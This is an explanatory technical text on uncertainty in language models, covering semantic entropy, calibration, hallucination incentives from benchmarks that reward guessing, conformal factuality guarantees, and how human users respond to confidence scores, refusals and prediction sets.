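Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets with six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They left out the reference passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for the small trained classifier. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in newer models.

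Long replies contain many claims, some right and some wrong. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split short biographies of 21 people into factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4, which had written the biographies, then answered each question three more times. They measured a claim's uncertainty as its average semantic entropy over these questions. On 150 claims, this measure detected errors better than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. Once the system had refused the most doubtful 20%, P(True) did slightly better on the rest.

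The grouping step can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model replied "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method groups replies only if each implies the other, and the year doesn't imply the full date, so it found two meanings and treated correct replies as uncertain. Replies can also differ because a question has many right answers. A model asked to "Name a river in France" can give a different correct answer each time and so have high semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate this aleatoric uncertainty from a lack of knowledge.

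### When every sample repeats the error

Sampling detects arbitrary answers, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, but it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. The ten-case example illustrates this if its three labels are treated as three possible meanings, each given by the model with the probability in the original table. The semantic entropy is then 0.32 bits for case 5, the confident mistake, the same as for cases 1 to 4, and about 1 bit for cases 6 to 10. With ten samples, there is a 60% chance that all the replies to case 5 give the same wrong answer and the measured entropy is zero.

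The deep ensemble singled out case 5 because its networks had learned different things. Ten samples from one language model all come from the same weights, so they show how widely that model spreads its probability but not what another model might have learned.

Outdated information can produce this kind of error. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and in a handful of cases their answers were inconsistent, which repeated sampling could reveal. But they sometimes presented old figures as current, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied to all of it. If a chatbot gives the same outdated figure in every sample, the semantic entropy is zero and repeated sampling does not reveal the error.

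### How post-training changed calibration

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a large body of text, using cross-entropy loss, and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example replies, human preferences or rewards for correct answers.

Early studies found that pretraining produced good calibration and reinforcement learning damaged it. Kadavath and colleagues reported that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), the model's expected calibration error on such questions rose from 0.007 before reinforcement learning to 0.074 after it.

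Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the study of calibration to free text. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence.

Pretraining does not directly target calibration of this confidence, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain how it can arise anyway. Suppose a model's top answer has a 70% share on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from every wording of that answer would lower the loss. For the split between the top answer and all others, the average loss falls from 0.696 at a share of 70% to 0.673 at 60%. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict, before its first token, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove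 that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. Their claim that training finds these improvements is only partly proved, and the main evidence for it is experimental.

More than 650 evaluations tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, regardless of their size or whether they replied with a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Among three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base version and one fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated than the version that had also learned from preferences. The first two were trained with cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule, while the preference loss is not.

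A simple calculation shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose the evidence supports answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and the model scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives A, it is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours a model that gives A in every sample, with an apparent confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. Training that fully maximised this reward would also reduce the semantic entropy to zero. The models that Farquhar and colleagues tested had all had some post-training and still gave varied replies, so a badly calibrated model can keep a useful ranking of its answers by uncertainty.

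Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration in the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues. Base models that wrote out their steps on school mathematics problems became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. This fits the explanation, because a model that needs several steps to reach an answer cannot predict at the start what the answer will be. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. The easier this was to learn, the better calibrated the underlying model was.

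### Why calibrated models still state falsehoods

A well-calibrated base model can still produce many plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. They use the model as a classifier that has to tell valid statements from errors. Half of its test cases are valid statements and half are random errors, and it accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model's own error rate then satisfies

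error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of possible valid statements, |E| is the number of possible errors, and δ measures a form of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small.

Suppose a person's birthday does not appear in the training text and the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Each probability is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong in half of its test cases. With δ = 0, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model names a date, its real error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. Kalai and colleagues show that facts seen only once cause a similar problem. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

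False answers are still avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out. The model in the birthday example spreads its probability over 365 dates, so ten samples would almost certainly disagree. It therefore has a usable confidence score, and it errs because it answers anyway.

### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", any guess is at least as good as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose models and training methods partly by their scores on these benchmarks.

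They propose telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence target between 0 and 1. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. This is Chow's rule with a referral cost of 1 − t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 gives 3 and a target of 0.9 gives 9.

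The ten cases show how the penalty changes which behaviour wins. Each entry is a total score.

| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every case | 7 | 4 | −2 | −20 |
| Answer cases 1–5, as one network would at a threshold of 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| Answer cases 1–4, as the ensemble would at that threshold | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

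Without a penalty, a developer who improved the confidence score and used it to abstain would see the result drop from 7 to 4.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to compare each model's ordinary replies with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they conflict. Under the usual scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard did better for every model and every penalty. With no penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

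The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Kalai and colleagues found that, without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that fewer than 90% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

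This experiment shows that whether a safeguard looks like an improvement can depend on the scoring rule. It does not show how much of today's guessing comes from such tests, because nobody retrained a model under the new rule. A stated penalty also cannot prevent a mistake like case 5, where the model's confidence is above the target.

### How often models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 leading models abstain, using 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning a model to reason step by step made its abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields it was trained on.

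*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models carry an internal signal of whether a problem has a solution, but often fail to abstain when it has none. If this signal is often present, training models to act on it could help more than improving it. Rewarding correct final answers does not encourage models to abstain when every training problem has an answer.

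The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual questions. This is the share of questions a model guessed at among those it did not answer correctly:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals)

A low rate means that the model declined most of the questions it did not answer correctly, but it does not measure how often a user receives a wrong answer. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4, while another gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 54. Their rates are 60% and 10%, yet both give six wrong answers. The first model has the lower selective risk, at 6% compared with 13%. A developer comparing the two also needs their accuracy and answer rates.

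### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct answers leaves the stated confidence untrained, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Many recent methods therefore add a proper scoring rule to the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason about its uncertainty and state a confidence q after its answer. The reward is

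reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.27. Since p² rises with p, the model still gains by finding better answers.

The choice of scoring rule matters because the model controls its answer as well as its confidence. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could get 0 by giving a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. The squared penalty removes this incentive because the expected reward is then p², which is never negative.

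Damani and colleagues report better calibration without a loss of accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. But calibration error often remained high on the unfamiliar kinds, and a model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

A scoring rule evaluates each stated confidence separately, whereas *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards each confidence according to which questions the model would then answer or decline across a whole set. This trains the ranking that a selective classifier needs. The method substantially raised the answer rate at low selective risk and lowered the AURC, both in the training domain and in others, while accuracy held steady or improved.

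### What the trained score measures

Better results after such training do not show what the model has learned to detect. Yax and colleagues examined this by training each of their ten models to predict, before answering, the probability it would give to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, although part of the rise may come from reading the confidence from a trained output instead of from text.

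They then compared the trained confidence with the consistency of each model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. It does not depend on which option is right. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, its accuracy on the question is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

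On medical topics absent from the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

Across all ten models, after training on arithmetic, stated confidence tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions but tracked answer consistency on science and medicine questions. After training on science or medicine, it tracked consistency on every subject. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency. The models had apparently learned both how well they do on particular kinds of question and how concentrated their own answers are, but only the second transferred.

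On unfamiliar topics, the trained score therefore has much the same weakness as semantic entropy. It takes one pass instead of ten but does not reliably detect confident mistakes. Yax and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may be impossible to detect from a model's internal signals, because a falsehood learned from the training text can produce the same signal as a truth. They tested only small models on multiple-choice questions without reasoning steps, so larger models that can check their own work might do better.

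*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results on transfer. It trains a separate companion model to judge a language model's answers and finds that confidence learned on mathematics carries over to factual questions. The two results can both hold, because a score that mostly follows consistency will still rank answers well on a new topic if most errors there are inconsistent ones. In the paper's tests on factual questions, agreement between repeated samples had an AUROC of 0.739 but a calibration error of 0.322, so it ranked answers fairly well but its confidence values were far from the actual accuracy.

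### Conformal guarantees for text

None of these scores guarantees a particular error rate. Conformal prediction can, but a prediction set that listed every acceptable text would be endless. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, solve this by removing claims from the text. For example, "born in Vienna in 1901" becomes "born in Vienna". The vaguer text is true in more possible situations, just as a prediction set with more labels covers more possible answers.

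A language model splits each reply into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score, such as the share of repeated samples that support it. People check the claims in a set of n calibration replies. For each of these replies, the developer records the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there is none. The threshold is the k-th smallest recorded value, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as in split conformal prediction. The system deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold from a new reply.

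Suppose nine calibration replies have highest false scores of 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For α = 0.2, k is 8 and the threshold is 0.7. If a new reply has four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the system keeps the first two. A filtered reply contains a false claim only if the original reply's highest false score is above the threshold, which happens at most 20% of the time if the replies are exchangeable.

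On biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto reached correctness guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. How much the system deletes depends on the score. If more than a share α of the calibration replies contain a false claim with a score close to 1, the threshold also rises close to 1 and the system deletes almost everything. An empty reply is useless but still satisfies the guarantee, because it contains no false claims.

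Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, address two of the method's weaknesses. The guarantee holds only on average, so the rate can be lower on some topics. To correct for this, they adapt the threshold to features of the question. They also let the guaranteed rate fall for hard questions, so that the reply keeps some content, and train the score to retain more true claims. Because the guaranteed rate varies, a user has to read it with each reply.

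Deleting claims one at a time can also break an argument. If the system removes the second step of a calculation, the third may be true but no longer follow from the remaining steps. Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, draw a graph of which steps depend on which and keep a step only if they also keep the steps that support it.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that either gives the whole answer or abstains. The model answers a question several times and rates how similar the answers are. If they are not similar enough, the system abstains. The threshold is set by conformal risk control, described in the section on conformal prediction. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention, so abstaining more often never raises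 the loss. In tests on question-answering datasets, the error rate stayed within the chosen limit. The method abstained much less than one based on log-probabilities when answers were long, and the two performed about equally well when answers were short.

With a limit of 20% and the original scores of the ten cases, this rule would answer cases 1 to 5. They contain one error, and adding 1 for the new case and dividing by 11 gives 2/11, or 18%. Answering all ten would give 4/11, or 36%.

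The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only a fifth of the questions, a 10% limit allows half of its answers to be wrong. A user who sees only the answers needs a limit on selective risk, such as the one Geifman and El-Yaniv provide.

Both approaches depend on calibration questions that resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure for a general chatbot because users may ask it about anything. They also depend on the calibration answers being graded correctly. If a language model grades them and makes the same error as the model under test, it will mark a false claim as true. The measured error rate will then meet the limit while the real one exceeds it.

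## What people do with confidence scores, refusals and prediction sets

A confidence score, a refusal or a prediction set prevents harm only if the person who receives it makes a better decision as a result. Whether they do depends on what they know, how they read the output and how many cases they have to handle.

### Learning to defer

A selective classifier refuses the cases where its own confidence is lowest. Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, as though the person taking over were equally good at all cases. In learning to defer, the system also estimates how likely the person is to be right. Suppose the classifier is right with probability p and the person with probability h, and a review costs r, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, and deferring has an expected cost of r + 1 − h. The system should therefore defer when

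h − p > r

Suppose the corrected scores for the ten cases are exact, so the classifier has an 80% chance of being right in each of cases 1 to 5 and a 60% chance in each of cases 6 to 10. A doctor has time to review five of the ten. Cases 1 to 5 involve an easily recognised condition, and the doctor is right 95% of the time. Cases 6 to 10 are blurred scans, where the doctor is right 55% of the time. The table shows the expected number of right answers.

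| Who decides | Cases 1–5 | Cases 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier decides every case | 4.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| Doctor takes the least confident cases, 6–10 | 4.00 | 2.75 | 6.75 |
| Doctor takes the cases where the doctor is stronger, 1–5 | 4.75 | 3.00 | 7.75 |

Refusing where the classifier is weak gives a worse result here than never refusing. Better calibration would not help, because the scores are already exact and carry no information about the doctor.

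To estimate h, the developer needs examples with both the person's answers and the true labels. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 method by Babbar and colleagues that learns when to defer to one particular expert, and a rule fitted to one doctor may not suit another.

### Free choice from a prediction set

Cresswell and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of prediction sets with 450 people. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the type of thing that a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal set with the same coverage. No group saw only the model's top answer, so the trial cannot show whether a set is better than a single label.

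People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three labels in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The conformal sets were smaller on average, and their size indicated how uncertain the model was, so either difference could explain the gain. When Cresswell and colleagues enlarged the emotion sets from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Sets did not consistently make people faster.

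The model alone was right on 67.2% of the comments, more often than the people it was helping. It also did better than them on names, but not on photographs. People working without help made more mistakes on the cases where the model's prediction sets were larger, so a selective classifier may pass people the cases that they too find hardest, like the blurred scans above.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with single answers. Each of 600 people labelled 16 images, choosing from a thousand labels. Average accuracy was 41% with no prediction, 63% with the top label and its probability, 64% with the top ten labels and their probabilities, and 66% with a conformal set built with RAPS. Seeing any prediction therefore affected accuracy far more than the form it took.

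Twelve of the 16 images had heavy blur, snow or frost added. On the easier ones, people were right about 90% of the time with the top label and 80% with a set. On the harder ones, people did better with sets than with either of the other predictions, but they did better than people with no help only where the sets were smaller:

| Hard altered images | No help | Top label | Top ten labels | Conformal set |
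|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets, 30 labels on average | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets, 91 labels on average | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The prediction sets contained the true label for 90% of these images, while the top ten labels contained it for 60% in the first row and 20% in the second. The 90% coverage was not guaranteed, because the alterations broke exchangeability. Despite the high coverage, people given 91 labels did no better than people given none.

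In both experiments, small sets were more useful than large ones on ordinary data. The results differed on whether a conformal set beats a list of fixed length. Cresswell and colleagues found that it did in every task, but their tasks had at most 20 possible labels and they showed no probabilities. Zhang and colleagues showed probabilities beside the fixed lists but not beside the sets, which may have helped people who saw the lists on easy images.

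### Forced choice from a prediction set

People can also make mistakes by rejecting a set that contains the right answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested a strict system that prevents this by requiring people to choose a label from the set. They compared it with a lenient version in which people could also pick "Other" and name a different label. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. People were more accurate with the strict version across the whole range of error rates that gave competitive results.

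People who must choose from the prediction set will make an error whenever it omits the true label, which happens in five cases out of 100 at 95% coverage. Choosing a label outside the set can help only in those five cases. If people do so in ten cases, at least five of those choices must be wrong.

The developer still has to choose an error rate that balances the size of the sets against how often they omit the correct answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez chose the rate by measuring how accurate people were when they used the sets. To reduce the number of trials, they assumed that someone who picks the right label from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it, so one answer provides information about several error rates.

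A follow-up paper, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), applied the restriction to a game about containing wildfires. An AI agent scored the possible moves, and players could choose only those with scores close to the best. Across 16,000 games, 1,600 players scored about 30% higher with this help than without it, and over 2% higher than the agent playing alone. The system did not use conformal prediction, so the result supports restricting people's choices but does not replicate the earlier experiment.

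Restricting people's choices also has drawbacks. In the experiment in *Give Me a Choice* (2024), people whose AI support left them one possible action made better and faster decisions than people with two, four or six, but felt less autonomous. A strict system can also force a mistake on an expert who would have been right alone. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes starting from the person's own set of candidates and combining it with the model's, with a safeguard against this kind of harm.

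### Why coverage does not determine accuracy

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two kinds of user. An expert always recognises the true label if the set contains it, so the expert's accuracy equals the coverage. A guesser picks a label from the set at random.

With a coverage target of 80%, the LAC sets and the APS sets each contain the true label in nine of the ten cases. The expert gets nine cases right with either. The guesser gets 6.3 right on average with the LAC sets and 4.5 with the larger APS sets. Accepting the classifier's top label would get seven right, so a set with good coverage can leave a user worse off than a single answer.

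Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that there is no well-defined best way to use a prediction set for someone who wants the best average outcome. A user can act directly on calibrated probabilities, but a set does not show which of its labels are more likely. Suppose three illnesses account for a half, a third and a sixth of cases, and a set with 95% coverage contains only the two rarer ones. One doctor might divide the 95% in proportion to how common each illness is, giving 63% and 32%. Another might treat the two as equally likely. Neither is necessarily right, because 95% is an average over all sets and may not apply to this one.

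The doctor may also have information that the model did not receive, for example from talking to the patient. Following the model could then lead to a worse decision than the doctor would have made alone. This applies equally to calibrated probabilities and prediction sets, because both reflect only the information the model received.

One answer to this critique is a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that prediction sets are the right output for users who want to guard against bad outcomes. Hullman and colleagues accept the result and think it may suit some medical decisions, but point out that not every user has this goal. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one set can serve several cautious users who value the outcomes differently.

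A more practical answer is to choose the sets that help people decide best, as in the forced-choice experiment. Hullman and colleagues warn that settings found this way may stop working if the task or the group of experts changes slightly. They recommend studying how people use sets, since someone who checks a prior judgement against a set may need a different design from someone who uses it as a shortlist.

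### When the system always answers

People may stop admitting ignorance if an AI system always offers an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the language model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In some groups, participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

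| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | no | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded advice on request | no | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | no | 17% | 1% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of any stakes | no | 32% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of any stakes | yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: as 3, with advice shown automatically | no | 35% | 1% |
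| 4: as 3, with advice shown automatically | yes | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with the AI. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 30 to 76. With money at stake, it rose from 38 to 74. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar effect in event planning. People randomly assigned to receive AI advice became more confident in the AI and in themselves.

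The payments made answering worthwhile only if a person was more than 50% sure of the answer. In the second experiment, without the AI, people with money at stake got 33% of the questions right and declined 21%, losing about 1.3 cents per question. With the AI, they got 17% right and declined 2%, losing about 6.4 cents per question. The payments made people ask for advice less often, but they still asked for it on about five of the six questions.

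These results suggest that developers should not rely on users to catch questions a system should have refused, because users may seldom abstain when the system seldom does. However, Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether a system that abstained or gave calibrated confidence would restore people's caution. They also did not test advice that is usually right, which would often be sensible to follow.

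Some evidence suggests that people respond to stated uncertainty. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants knew the coverage of their conformal sets and chose a label from the set at about that rate. For photographs, the stated coverage was 94% and people chose from the set 95% of the time. They therefore chose labels outside the set about as often as they should have, but this does not show that they did so when the set lacked the correct label.

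### The reviewers' workload

If a system answers 90% of the 10,000 cases it receives each day, people have to review the other 1,000. At three minutes each, this takes 50 hours a day, or just over seven hours each for seven people. Prediction sets can require more work, because a person has to choose from every set with more than one label. Checking all 10,000 sets at half a minute each would take about 83 hours.

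The value of the reviews depends on how much more accurate the reviewers are than the classifier. Suppose the classifier would be right in 70% of the refused cases and the reviewers, who also find these cases hard, are right in 75%. The 1,000 reviews then prevent 50 errors, or one per hour of work. If the system instead deferred 1,000 cases where the reviewers had a 15-point advantage, as the doctor had in cases 1 to 5, the same work would prevent 150 errors.

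The number of refusals can also change suddenly. If a new scanner makes the classifier less confident and it answers only 80% of 10,000 daily cases, people must review the other 2,000. A team that can review 1,000 a day falls another 1,000 behind every day. Lowering the confidence threshold would send fewer cases to review, but the system would then answer more of the cases it was least sure about.
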